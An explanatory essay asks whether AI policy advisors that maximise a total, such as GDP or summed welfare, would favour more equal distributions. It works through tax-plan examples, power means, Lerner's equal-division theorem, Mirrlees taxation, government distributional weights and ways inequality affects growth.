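# Would AI advisors that pursue a total come to care about equality?

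## The question and the terms it needs

Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether someone who cares only about a total, such as a nation's income or the sum of its people's happiness, has any reason to care how it is distributed. The same question now arises for AI advisors, which are AI systems that recommend policies or allocations affecting many people, whether or not they also carry them out. Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, would now use AI tools rather than staff economists for much of the council's daily analysis. Jared Bernstein, who held the post under President Biden, objected that busy people in the White House mostly want to hear how a figure fits their agenda.

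An AI advisor gets its goal from training and instructions, and the most readily available goals in economics are totals. These are aggregate goals, meaning that they score an outcome by a single total across people, regardless of how they share it. An advisor that pursues an aggregate goal might still favour more equal shares if they make the total larger.

### Two tax plans, three advisors

Suppose a government asks an AI advisor to choose between two tax plans for a country of four households. Under Plan A, their yearly incomes after tax, in thousands of dollars, are 10, 10, 10 and 70. Under Plan B, they are 18, 18, 18 and 36. The total is 100 under Plan A but only 90 under Plan B, because Plan B's higher taxes discourage some work and cost money to administer.

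An advisor with an output goal adds up money or goods. Its target might be gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. A dollar counts the same whoever gets it, so this advisor recommends Plan A and would do so just as firmly if one household got the whole 100.

An advisor with a welfare goal adds up people's well-being, so it needs a rule that converts income into well-being. If well-being rises with the square root of income, each extra unit of income adds less well-being the more a person already has, which is called diminishing marginal utility. Under this rule, Plan A scores 17.9 and Plan B scores 18.7, so the advisor recommends Plan B. A different rule can reverse the recommendation. If well-being rises with income to the power 0.8, the benefit of extra income shrinks more slowly, and Plan A scores higher, by 48.9 to 47.9. The advisor gives no weight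 to equality itself in either calculation.

Economists who study taxes mostly work with welfare goals. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a language model proposes tax schedules for a population of workers. The paper points out that optimal-tax theory since James Mirrlees has added up utility, the economist's measure of well-being, and not after-tax income. GDP is more often a target in budgets and headlines.

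Another advisor might give distribution final value, meaning that its goal refers to the shares themselves. It might subtract a penalty for inequality from the total, or give more weight to gains for the worse off. If either adjustment is large enough, the advisor recommends Plan B even under the gentler curve, where Plan B has less total income and less total well-being.

Under the square-root rule, the welfare-goal advisor and the advisor with a direct concern for distribution both recommend Plan B, so a minister who reads only the recommendation cannot tell which advisor wrote it. Both show a distributive concern, which is a disposition to favour more equal shares, or gains to the worse off, whether as a means or as an end.

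The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) distinguishes distributive equality, where people get equal shares of some good, from relational equality, where people stand as equals without hierarchy or domination. The tax plans concern distributive equality, of income or of well-being. Relations between people matter here only insofar as unequal shares affect them.

### Means and ends

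A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is perhaps good because it pleases them. The chain eventually ends with something that is good for its own sake.

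The welfare-goal advisor favours Plan B because it benefits the three poorer households, and values those gains because they increase total well-being. Equal shares are a means to that total. An advisor with a direct concern for distribution can also favour the plan for the equal shares themselves. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Egalitarianism*, makes the same distinction between people. Someone who favours equality because it fosters solidarity is an instrumental egalitarian, while someone who thinks justice itself requires equality is a non-instrumental one.

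Many writers say "intrinsic" where "final" is the safer word. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people treat two contrasts as one: intrinsic versus extrinsic goodness, and ends versus means. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that intrinsic value in G. E. Moore's sense depends on a thing's internal properties, while final value is value as an end. It adds that several philosophers hold that a thing can have final value without intrinsic value. The contrast between ends and means is the one that matters for an advisor.

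The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, gives a test case for telling the two kinds of concern apart, which he calls the Divided World. Two halves of humanity do not know of each other's existence, as if nobody had yet crossed the Atlantic. In one possible state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. The numbers stand for well-being, and Parfit stipulates that one more unit does about as much good for someone at 200 as for someone at 100, so the figures already account for money being worth less to the rich. Because the two halves have no contact, the inequality cannot cause envy or conflict between them, or put one half in the power of the other.

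That removes every reason to favour equality as a means. The unequal state has the higher average, 150 against 145, so an advisor with a welfare goal picks it. An advisor that still picks 145 for everyone must give distribution some final value. An advisor that picks the unequal state may also value equality for its own sake, but give it too little weight to make up for the lost 5 points, or value it only within a single community.

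"Instrumental reasoning alone" means that the goal is fixed and every other concern matters only if it serves that goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for this kind of reasoning, that is, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. If that is right, making an output-goal advisor more intelligent makes it better at raising output but does not ensure that equality will become one of its final goals.

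An advisor that pursues a total could still favour equality as a means. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. His main example is survival, since even an agent that places no final value on its own survival usually has to keep existing to get what it does value. The argument about equality is similar but applies to a much narrower range of goals, those that add something up over people. Bostrom also warns against thinking of such instrumental goals as drives. People file tax returns every year to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An advisor that favours equality purely as a means would likewise have no drive towards it.

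### A measure of inequality and a family of goals

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. It is the average income gap between households divided by twice the mean income. The average pairs each household with every household, including itself, so Plan A's four households make sixteen pairings. Six of them have a gap of 60 and the rest have none, so the average gap is 22.5. The mean income is 25, so the Gini is 22.5 divided by 50, which is 0.45, or 45 on the 0 to 100 scale that many studies use. The same calculation gives 0.15 for Plan B. With four households, the highest possible Gini is 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the group grows.

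The Gini doesn't measure how much there is to share. It stays the same if every income doubles, and it falls to 0 if everyone becomes equally destitute. Designers who want distribution to count therefore combine it with something else. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), another simulation with a language model as tax planner, scores each tax system by multiplying equality by productivity. Equality is 1 minus a normalised Gini, and productivity is average wealth. If we use average income instead of average wealth and divide each Gini by its maximum of 0.75, Plan A scores 0.4 × 25 = 10 and Plan B scores 0.8 × 22.5 = 18.

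A neater way to build distribution into a goal is the power mean of well-being. For n people with well-being u₁ to uₙ, and a number p that the designer picks, it is

M(p) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) uses this formula to treat several familiar goals as one family. At p = 1 it gives the plain average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the total if the number of people is fixed. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of everyone's well-being. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the well-being of the worst-off person.

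An example from *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) shows what p does. It compares 1,000 people who all have well-being 45 with 500 people at 80 and 500 at 20. The power means are as follows.

| p | Half at 80, half at 20 | Everyone at 45 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | unequal |
| 1/2 | 45 | 45 | tie |
| 0 | 40 | 45 | equal |
| −1 | 32 | 45 | equal |
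| towards −∞ | approaches 20 | 45 | equal |

So a designer who thinks the equal outcome is better has to set p below one half. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes the sum and the level of the worst off as two ends of a spectrum. For p below 1, the formula rewards moving well-being from the better off to the worse off, provided that no one's well-being is negative. Goals that fit the priority view, on which a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, lie between the two ends. At the worst-off end, a transfer to the person at the bottom is worth making even if most of it is lost on the way. A welfare goal has p = 1, and any p below 1 makes distribution part of the goal itself.

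All this assumes that the numbers in the formula measure well-being. If they are incomes instead, the formula's meaning changes. The welfare-goal advisor above added up the square roots of incomes, which ranks tax plans exactly as a power mean of incomes with p = 1/2 would. One designer might choose that formula to describe how money turns into well-being, and another to favour the poor, but their advisors would rank all tax plans the same way.

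People also mix up the two readings when they judge by intuition. MacAskill and colleagues convert their example into money, using a standard estimate of how quickly the benefit of extra income declines, and get $13,500 for everyone in the equal outcome, compared with $10,000 for half the people and $50,000 for the other half in the unequal one. They suspect that people who object to the unequal outcome are treating units of well-being as if they were units of money.

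### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting an advisor with an aggregate goal to favour equality goes like this:

1. The advisor pursues a total.
2. More equal shares raise that total directly.
3. More equal shares do not lower the total, and may raise it, through growth and social effects.
4. The advisor can know this.
5. So the advisor will favour equality, and will go on doing so.

Much of the argument is old. Utilitarians hold that only the sum of well-being matters, but MacAskill and colleagues explain that they care about equality in practice because money does more good where people have less of it and because great inequality may cause social conflict. This explanation contains short versions of steps 2 and 3. Steps 1 and 4 involve the AI system. The steps call for quite different kinds of evidence, so it makes sense to examine them in turn.

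Step 1 concerns how people build AI systems. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies one version of this method with a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society both rank gambles by the standard axioms of rational choice, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then the social ranking must follow the sum of individual utilities. This gives a reason to train on a reward that adds up users' utilities, though the paper concedes that it defines utilities over sure outcomes, while the theorem is about gambles. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead describes the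 standard method as largely avoiding the question of how to reconcile people's differing preferences.

Even in tax simulations, some planners do not maximise a simple total of utility. Karten and colleagues' planner maximises a sum in which each worker's utility is divided by their pre-tax income, so a unit of utility counts a seventh as much for someone who earns 70 as for someone who earns 10.

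In step 2, "directly" means before anyone works, saves or votes differently. Moving a dollar from one household to another doesn't directly change the sum of dollars, so any reason an advisor with an output goal has to favour equality must come from step 3. An advisor with a welfare goal can find reasons in both steps.

Step 3 is a claim about economies and societies, and it is stronger than necessary for a welfare-goal advisor. For that advisor, the losses in step 3 only have to be smaller than the gains in step 2. Under the square-root rule, for example, Plan B scored higher even though it lost a tenth of total income.

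Step 4 requires more than steps 2 and 3 being true. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. But the advisor also needs evidence good enough to settle the matter, and it must make its recommendation before it has all the evidence.

Step 5 makes two claims, one about what the advisor will recommend now and one about what it will keep recommending. Equality is a subgoal in this argument. Bostrom holds that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals from change but will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more.

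## From a total of welfare to more equal shares

Step 2 of the argument rests on an old observation about money. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, held that a richer person is usually happier than a poorer one, but not in proportion to their wealth. He concluded that total happiness grows as wealth is shared more equally. Bentham still put security of property ahead of equality, because people who expect to lose what they produce will produce less. Francis Edgeworth applied the idea to taxation in 1897, and Arthur Pigou gave it its best-known form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou argued that moving income from a rich person to a poorer one raises total satisfaction if the two have similar temperaments and the transfer doesn't shrink the national income. Most of the later dispute is about these two conditions.

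### A fixed sum and identical people

Suppose a planner has a fixed sum of money to divide, and everyone turns income into well-being by the same rule, u. Marginal utility diminishes, meaning each extra dollar adds less well-being than the one before, so u is concave. Whenever one person has more than another, the planner can raise total well-being by moving a little money from the richer person to the poorer one, who gains more than the richer person loses. The total is therefore highest when everyone has an equal share.

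The planner picks incomes y₁ to yₙ that add up to Y and maximise u(y₁) + … + u(yₙ). At the best division, marginal utility u′(yᵢ) must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the planner could raise the total by moving money to someone with a higher marginal utility. Because u′ always falls as income rises, two people have the same marginal utility only if they have the same income. Each person therefore gets Y/n.

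Economists often assume that well-being is logarithmic in income, which means that a 1 per cent rise in income adds the same amount of well-being at every income. If one person has an income of 100,000 and another has 20,000, moving 10,000 from the first to the second changes the richer person's well-being by ln(90,000/100,000) = −0.105 and the poorer person's by ln(30,000/20,000) = +0.405, so the total rises by 0.30. The poorer person needs only 2,222 to gain 0.105, so the transfer still raises the total if up to about 78 per cent of it is lost on the way.

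An advisor with an output goal gains nothing from the same transfer, and any leak makes it a loss.

The welfare-goal advisor accepts a larger leak when the curve bends more sharply. Economists measure this bend by the elasticity of marginal utility, μ. When income rises by 1 per cent, the value of one more dollar falls by about μ per cent. Logarithmic well-being has μ = 1, the square-root rule has μ = 0.5, and a straight line, where every dollar does the same amount of good, has μ = 0. For a small transfer from someone with r times the recipient's income, the largest acceptable leak is 1 − r^(−μ). The two tax plans in the opening example rank equally at a μ of about 0.26, and Plan B ranks higher at any larger value.

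### A planner who cannot tell people apart

People obviously differ in how much good money does them. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued that a planner who maximises total well-being should divide income equally anyway, if the planner has no idea who differs in which way. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, presents the theorem in the more general form that Amartya Sen gave it in 1973. It needs four assumptions:

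1. There is a fixed total income to divide.
2. Each person's well-being is a concave function of income, though different people may have different functions.
3. Social welfare is a concave function of everyone's well-being, rises when anyone's well-being rises, and treats people symmetrically.
4. Each well-being function is as likely to belong to one person as to any other.

Equal shares then maximise expected social welfare. Lerner used the plain sum of well-being in assumption 3. This sum counts as concave, so the theorem covers an advisor with a welfare goal. Sen's version also covers goals that give extra weight to the worse off.

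For a plain sum, the proof is short. The planner gives everyone the same odds of having each function, so everyone's expected well-being at any given income is the same average of all the functions. That average is concave because each function is concave. As far as the planner can tell, everyone is identical, so the classical argument applies.

Stewart works through a case in which a planner divides $100 between two people. One person's well-being equals their income, and the other's equals the square root of their income. Equal shares produce a total of 50 + 7.07 = 57.07, regardless of which person is which. If the planner gives one person $99.75 and the other $0.25, the total is 100.25 when the larger share goes to the person whose well-being equals their income, and 10.24 when it goes to the other. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 55.2, so equal shares are better.

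Critics attacked the fourth assumption. The economist Ian Little wrote in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." A planner with no evidence about who has which function also has no evidence that the odds are even. Sen and others answered with a version that uses no probabilities, in which equal shares maximise the lowest total that could result. In the example, equal shares secure 57.07 and avoid any risk of 10.24. But as Stewart points out, a planner who looks only at the worst case will turn down enormous gains to avoid trivial losses.

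Stewart's own approach keeps probabilities but makes them imprecise. It represents complete ignorance as the set of all possible probability assignments. Each division then has a range of expected values, so "maximise expected welfare" no longer picks out a single rule. A cautious rule, which compares the bottom ends of the ranges, allows equal shares. An optimistic rule, which compares the top ends, rejects them in the example, since 57 is less than 100. A permissive rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi allows any division that is best under at least one probability assignment, which includes both the equal and the lopsided division.

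So equal shares remain permissible under five of the six rules that Stewart considers, but they are often not the only permissible choice. One way to rule out the others is to combine the cautious rule with a social welfare function that is averse to unequal well-being. But this makes distribution part of the goal, whereas a plain total ignores distribution. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (Thistle 2007) relaxes other assumptions of Lerner's, including the even odds. How much a planner must then know about who has which function depends on how well it can measure and compare people's well-being.

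All of these results concern goods that people can divide. Stewart recalls an example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which a planner has one indivisible good to give to one of two people, who would benefit equally from it. A planner who maximises the total has no preference between tossing a coin and handing the good to the first person.

### When the advisor knows who is who

Lerner assumes that the planner does not know who gains most from money. An AI advisor that works from people's health records, purchases and conversations may know a good deal about them, and the more it learns about who gains most, the weaker this reason for equal shares becomes. In Stewart's example, an advisor that is only 55 per cent confident about who has the straight line maximises expected well-being by giving that person about $95 of the $100. Once it is certain, it gives them $99.75, and the total rises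 from 57 to 100.

The effect is so drastic because, when well-being rises in a straight line with income, each extra unit of money adds as much well-being as the last. If well-being is instead logarithmic in income for both people, and one of them gains twice as much as the other from any given percentage rise, an advisor that is 60 per cent sure which person gains more splits the money about 53 to 47 in that person's favour. An advisor that is certain splits it 67 to 33.

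Sen used a case like this one as an objection to utilitarianism in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). One of two people has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Suppose the advisor has 90 to divide and the other person's utility is the logarithm of income. At an income of y, marginal utility is 1/y for the other person and 1/(2y) for the disabled person. The advisor maximises the total by making these equal, which gives the other person 60 and the disabled person 30. The disabled person, who already gets less well-being from any given income, also receives half as much income as the other. Sen proposed the opposite principle, that someone who is worse off at every level of income should receive more income.

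The size of the gap depends on μ. If the disabled person gets half as much welfare from each extra unit, the split is 72 to 18 at μ = 0.5 and about 57 to 33 at μ = 1.25. If welfare rises in a straight line with resources for both people, the other person gets everything, as Stewart notes of a similar case.

A disability can also impose a fixed expense. Suppose the disabled person has to spend the first 20 on equipment and after that gains from income exactly as the other person does. The advisor then gives the disabled person 55 and the other person 35. The disabled person is worse off at every income in both this case and the previous one, but gets the smaller share there and the larger share here, because the advisor gives more to whoever benefits more from extra money. The advisor would need to know which case it faced, and it couldn't learn this from data on how satisfied people are at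 their present income alone.

Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is an extreme case of the same problem. The monster gains more well-being from whatever others give up than they lose, so an advisor that maximises the total has to keep giving it more. Diminishing marginal utility limits this somewhat. If well-being is logarithmic in income, a monster that gains 1,000 times as much as anyone else, in a population of 1,000 ordinary people, receives half of all income and the others share the rest equally, which is still an appalling result for them. No such monster is known to exist, but people who know how the advisor works have a reason to exaggerate how much they would gain.

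### Ability, effort and the leaky bucket

So far the total to be shared has been fixed. James Mirrlees, whose 1971 paper founded the modern theory of optimal taxation, let people choose how much to work and differ in how much they produce per hour. He also derived the odd policy that a planner maximising total well-being would choose if it could see each person's ability directly.

Take two people, one of whom produces 1 unit per hour of work and the other 2. Each has well-being ln(c) − h²/2, where c is consumption and h is hours of work on some convenient scale. Left alone, each works 1 hour and consumes what they produce, which gives the less able person well-being of −0.5 and the more able person 0.19. The planner raises the total by giving both the same consumption, 1.58, because they benefit equally from it, and by making the more able person work twice as long as the less able one,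 because their hours yield twice as much. The less able person ends up at 0.26 and the more able one at −0.34, so the more able person is now worse off. Total well-being rises from −0.31 to −0.08.

Although both people consume the same amount, the less able person has higher well-being. The more able person also has good reason to hide their talent. If they produced only as much as the other person, they could work a quarter of the hours and have a well-being of 0.41. A government that sees earnings but not ability can't carry out the plan, and has to let more able people keep enough of their earnings that they go on working. An AI advisor that could infer ability from school and work records would be less constrained, and a welfare goal would then push it uncomfortably close to a tax on talent.

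The usual metaphor for this constraint comes from *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), in which the American economist Arthur Okun describes society carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost to administration, and some is never earned because people work and save less when they keep less of the proceeds. Okun asked his readers how much leakage they would accept before stopping the transfers. An advisor with a welfare goal has a definite answer, which depends on μ and on the two people's incomes.

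The leak itself depends on how heavily the government already taxes. Suppose it taxes all earnings at a single rate t and shares out the revenue equally. Let e stand for how strongly people respond, so that when they keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar, they earn e per cent more. If the government raises the rate slightly, the fraction of the expected extra revenue that disappears is

leak = e × t / (1 − t).

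If e is 0.25, near the middle of the range that Emmanuel Saez and colleagues drew from American studies in 2012, the leak is 6 per cent at a tax rate of 20 per cent, 25 per cent at a rate of 50 per cent, and 100 per cent at a rate of 80 per cent. Raising the rate above 80 per cent brings in less money.

A welfare-goal advisor keeps raising the tax rate until the leak cancels out the benefit of moving money to people who need it more. Suppose people lose half as much well-being from paying a dollar of tax as everyone together would gain from sharing a dollar equally. The advisor then stops when the leak reaches one half, which happens at a tax rate of 67 per cent if e is 0.25 and 50 per cent if e is 0.5. These rates are somewhat too high, because the tax itself narrows the income gap and so reduces the benefit of raising it further. Mirrlees had expected his analysis to support high tax rates,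 and wrote that it had not. An advisor that maximises output would set this tax at zero.

The formula covers only how people's earnings respond. It leaves out effects on a country's long-run growth, which could increase the losses from redistribution or even offset them.

### How fast marginal utility falls

The remaining unknown is μ. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) assessed the evidence on μ for HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. They put the plausible range for the United Kingdom at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. The table lists the main figures from the review's *Technical Annexes* and the largest leak each would justify in the earlier transfer of 10,000 from a person with 100,000 to a person with 20,000.

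| Basis of the figure | μ | Largest acceptable leak |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer in a 2018 survey of economists | 1 | 78% |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 1.25 | 85% |
| Life satisfaction at different incomes | 1.32 | 87% |
| How steeply UK income tax rises | 1.52 | 90% |
| How consumption responds to interest rates | 1.58 | 91% |
| How much insurance people buy | 2.19 | 97% |

Pooling the British estimates from taxes, interest rates, insurance and life satisfaction gives a μ of 1.53, but the methods measure rather different things. The tax method assumes that politicians set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being, and solves for the μ that fits the actual schedule. If a taxpayer pays 20 per cent of their income overall and 30 per cent on the last pound, the implied μ is ln(0.7)/ln(0.8), or 1.6. But tax schedules also reflect bargaining, worries about incentives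 and the need for revenue, as the *Technical Annexes* acknowledge. Insurance purchases and saving show how people treat their own risks and future.

Step 2 requires a measure of how much good an extra pound does people at different incomes, and only the life-satisfaction figure comes close to this. That figure assumes that people with different incomes use the survey's scale in the same way, and its confidence interval includes 1. An AI advisor that took its μ from the tax figure would partly be copying the taste for redistribution reflected in a society's existing taxes, so some of its concern for equality would come from political choices rather than facts about well-being.

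The disagreement hardly matters for very unequal incomes, because every figure in the table would justify the transfer even if three quarters of the money were lost. It matters more when incomes are closer. If the richer person has only twice as much, the largest acceptable loss on a small transfer is 50 per cent at μ = 1, 58 per cent at 1.25 and 75 per cent at 2.

### Distributional weights in government

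Governments already use numbers like these, so an AI advisor that followed official methods would inherit them. British officials compare public projects with a manual called the Green Book. Its basic method adds up benefits and costs in pounds, whoever receives them, so a transfer between two people cancels out. In the terms used here, that is an output goal. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) also lets officials multiply each group's gains and losses by a welfare weight:

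weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

The exponent is an estimate of μ, and incomes are adjusted for household size. If the national median is £40,000, a pound counts as £0.30 for a household with £100,000 and £2.46 for one with £20,000. Moving £1,000 from the first to the second produces a net gain of £2,158 with weights (−£304 + £2,462) and zero without them. Officials who use the weights must show both the weighted and unweighted results.

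HM Treasury also tells officials to generally leave out the economic cost of raising taxes, because ministers have already fixed departmental budgets, and not to compare options by their effect on GDP, because most projects are too small to change it noticeably. Both omissions make sense when choosing between two bus routes, but an advisor that applied the same method to tax policy would count the gain from redistribution and miss most of the economic loss it causes.

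The weights also fit poorly with other British guidance. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets μ at 1.0 when it compares present with future consumption, on the grounds that an extra pound will do less good when people are richer. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both the weights and discounting, mainly for simplicity, though they accept that inequality between people differs from inequality between dates. They also found that government departments use the weights inconsistently.

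The United States adopted similar weights and soon dropped them. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations. The options it added included weights based on the marginal utility of income (Fraas, Graham and colleagues 2025, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*). The formula resembled the British one, with an exponent of 1.4. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The Trump administration rescinded it within weeks of the January date (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

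The weights had drawn opposition well before then. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the experts who reviewed the draft thought its changes to distributional analysis ill-advised. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that the weights assume everyone has the same utility function, and that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. But Equitable Growth (2025), a Washington research group, argues that many federal agencies could calculate such weights in practice.

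To illustrate the point about property, suppose a flood barrier can protect either $1,000 of property owned by a household with twice the median income or $600 owned by a household with half the median. With the American weights, protecting the richer household's property counts as about $380 and protecting the poorer household's as about $1,580. But the government could protect the richer household, tax it $900 and give the money to the poorer one. As long as less than a third of the money is lost in the transfer, both households do better than if the barrier protected the poorer one. An advisor with a welfare goal ought to prefer that plan if the transfer will actually happen, and otherwise the weighted comparison is the better guide.

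The British weights also assume identical utility functions, but this is a less serious flaw than it sounds. Official weights depend only on income, so they treat a disabled person and a utility monster with the same income alike. In effect, anyone who uses them must act like Lerner's planner, who doesn't know how much each person enjoys money. A government that wanted an AI advisor to keep favouring equal shares could require it to use the published weights and ignore anything else it had learned about how much each person enjoys money. The advisor would then also have to ignore the needs of the person who must spend the first 20 on equipment.

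## How inequality could slow or speed growth

An advisor with an output goal has no reason to use distributional weights, so its case for equal shares depends entirely on step 3 of the argument. In *Income Inequality and Economic Growth*, Capretti and Tonni (2026) list eight ways inequality could slow growth and three ways it could speed it up. These mechanisms operate under different conditions and call for different policies, so an advisor has to judge which ones apply in the country it advises.

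### Schooling that poor families cannot pay for

Suppose schooling costs 20, and a child who goes to school earns nothing until adulthood. A child who skips school earns 10 when young and another 10 as an adult. Savings grow by 50 per cent between youth and adulthood, but young borrowers pay 150 per cent interest, because lenders must spend money tracking people who might disappear without repaying.

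Suppose school costs 20, and a talented girl whose family has no savings would earn 70 as an adult if she went. If she borrowed the 20, she would have to repay 50 and would keep 20. She would earn 25 by going straight to work, so she works. If her family had 20 of its own to spend, school would leave her 15 better off than work. A less able boy, who would earn only 60 with schooling, goes to school because his family has 40. An output-goal advisor has good reason to move 20 from his family to hers. Both children then go to school, and total income, after paying for schooling, rises by 15.

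Galor and Zeira (1988), in *Income Distribution and Macroeconomics*, built a model of this kind, and a journal published it in 1993. All children in the model have the same ability, so the loss doesn't depend on wasted talent. Every child would go to school if they could borrow at the rate that savers earn. Because they can't, only those who inherit at least a certain amount go:

threshold = [wₙ(2 + r) + h(1 + i) − wₛ] / (i − r).

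Here wₙ is the unskilled wage in each period, wₛ the skilled wage, h the cost of schooling, r the interest rate for savers and i the rate for borrowers. With the numbers above, the threshold is 15 for a child who would earn 60.

In a poor country the same threshold can be a reason against equal shares. If two families have 10 each, neither child goes to school. If one family has all 20, one child goes. So credit constraints favour equality only where there is enough wealth that sharing it equally lifts more families over the threshold than it pushes below.

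The effects also last for generations, because skilled workers leave more to their children. Families in the model settle at one of two levels of wealth, and a country that starts out rich but with its wealth held by a few people ends up poor. Galor and Zeira mention a remedy that leaves existing fortunes alone. The government subsidises education and later recovers the cost by taxing skilled workers, which avoids the expense of tracking each borrower.

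### Votes for higher taxes

*Distributive Politics and Economic Growth* (Alesina and Rodrik, 1991) argues that inequality can slow growth through politics. In the model, a tax on capital pays for public services that make businesses more productive, such as law and order. A low tax speeds up growth because the services are worth more than they cost, but beyond some rate the tax slows growth by discouraging saving. People who live mainly from their wages prefer a higher rate than the one that maximises growth. Under majority rule, the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, decides the rate. When a few people own most of the capital, the median voter owns little of it and votes for a higher tax than is best for growth.

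In the paper's numerical example, the effect of inequality on growth is tiny. The fastest possible growth is 8.90 per cent a year. If everyone owns the same amount of capital, voters choose a tax that lowers growth to 8.72 per cent. If the median voter owns only half the average amount, growth is 8.69 per cent. Other assumptions could produce a larger gap, but an advisor should not assume a mechanism is important merely because its logic is sound.

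Alesina and Rodrik also show that only a government that cares solely about capital owners would choose the fastest growth. Raising the tax rate slightly above the growth-maximising level barely slows growth but noticeably increases what workers can consume. An advisor whose goal is welfare would therefore accept some of this slowdown, while an advisor whose goal is output would count all of it as a loss.

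*On the impact of inequality on growth, human development, and governance* (Ferreira, Gisselquist and Tarp, 2021) summarises a different argument by Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini for a similar conclusion. They argue that people invest less if they expect taxes and regulation to take the proceeds, and that inequality makes such policies more likely. The expectation alone can reduce investment. In one version of a model in *Inequality and Growth* (Bénabou, 1996), everyone ends up with the same income before tax, so the tax redistributes nothing, but people still save less because of it.

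The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that unequal countries vote for more redistribution. Ferreira and colleagues describe an objection by Hongyi Li and Heng-fu Zou. In Li and Zou's model, the government can spend on services that people enjoy as well as on those that help production. A more equal country may then choose higher taxes and grow more slowly. Rich people may also have political influence beyond their votes, which would keep taxes down.

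The mechanism gives an advisor a reason to recommend measures that spread the ownership of capital more widely, so that fewer voters want higher taxes on capital. Even if the mechanism is strong, it gives no reason to recommend the taxes themselves, since they slow growth.

### Unrest and bribed courts

*Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment* (Alesina and Perotti, 1996) proposes that inequality causes discontent, which makes politics unstable, and that people invest less when they can't tell what will happen to their property. In Bénabou's version, two groups can each invest or grab what the other has produced. How fast this economy can grow depends on the mismatch between income and power, not on income inequality alone, because a group that earns little but has a lot of power gains most from grabbing. The rich may then do better by giving up some land, or paying for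 the schooling of the poor, than by defending everything they own.

The poor are not the only people who take what belongs to others. Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer (2002), in *The Injustice of Inequality*, distinguish "Robin Hood" redistribution, in which the poor take from the rich, from "King John" redistribution, in which the rich use courts and regulators to take from everyone else. In their model, a person whose investment someone else has seized can sue. Both sides offer the judge a bribe, and each can punish a judge who takes the bribe and then rules the other way. The judge also gets some satisfaction, V, from ruling correctly. The victim wins if

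V > power of the offender − power of the victim,

where power means the harm that each can do to the judge. If V is 3, a victim with power 8 wins against an offender with power 10, but a victim with power 4 loses. Adding 5 to the power of both litigants changes neither result. Powerful people therefore take from weaker ones when they expect to win in court, and the weaker ones stop investing.

In the model, more honest judges (a larger V) weaken the link between inequality and theft. An advisor could therefore recommend court reform instead of redistribution, although rich people who profit from corrupt courts have a strong incentive to obstruct it. The model covers civil disputes, not street crime, but Glaeser and colleagues cite cross-country evidence that more unequal countries have more violent crime, even after controlling for poverty.

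### Saving, effort and invention

The oldest argument that inequality speeds growth is that rich people save a larger share of their income. *From Physical to Human Capital Accumulation* (Galor and Moav, 2004) cites American estimates that the poorest fifth of households save 3 per cent of their income and the top 5 per cent save 44 per cent. If the same percentages applied to each extra dollar, moving $1,000 from the top group to the bottom one would reduce saving by $410, leaving less to invest in factories and machines. But some studies find that inequality has no significant effect on a country's total saving, and a country that attracts foreign investment depends less on the savings of its own rich.

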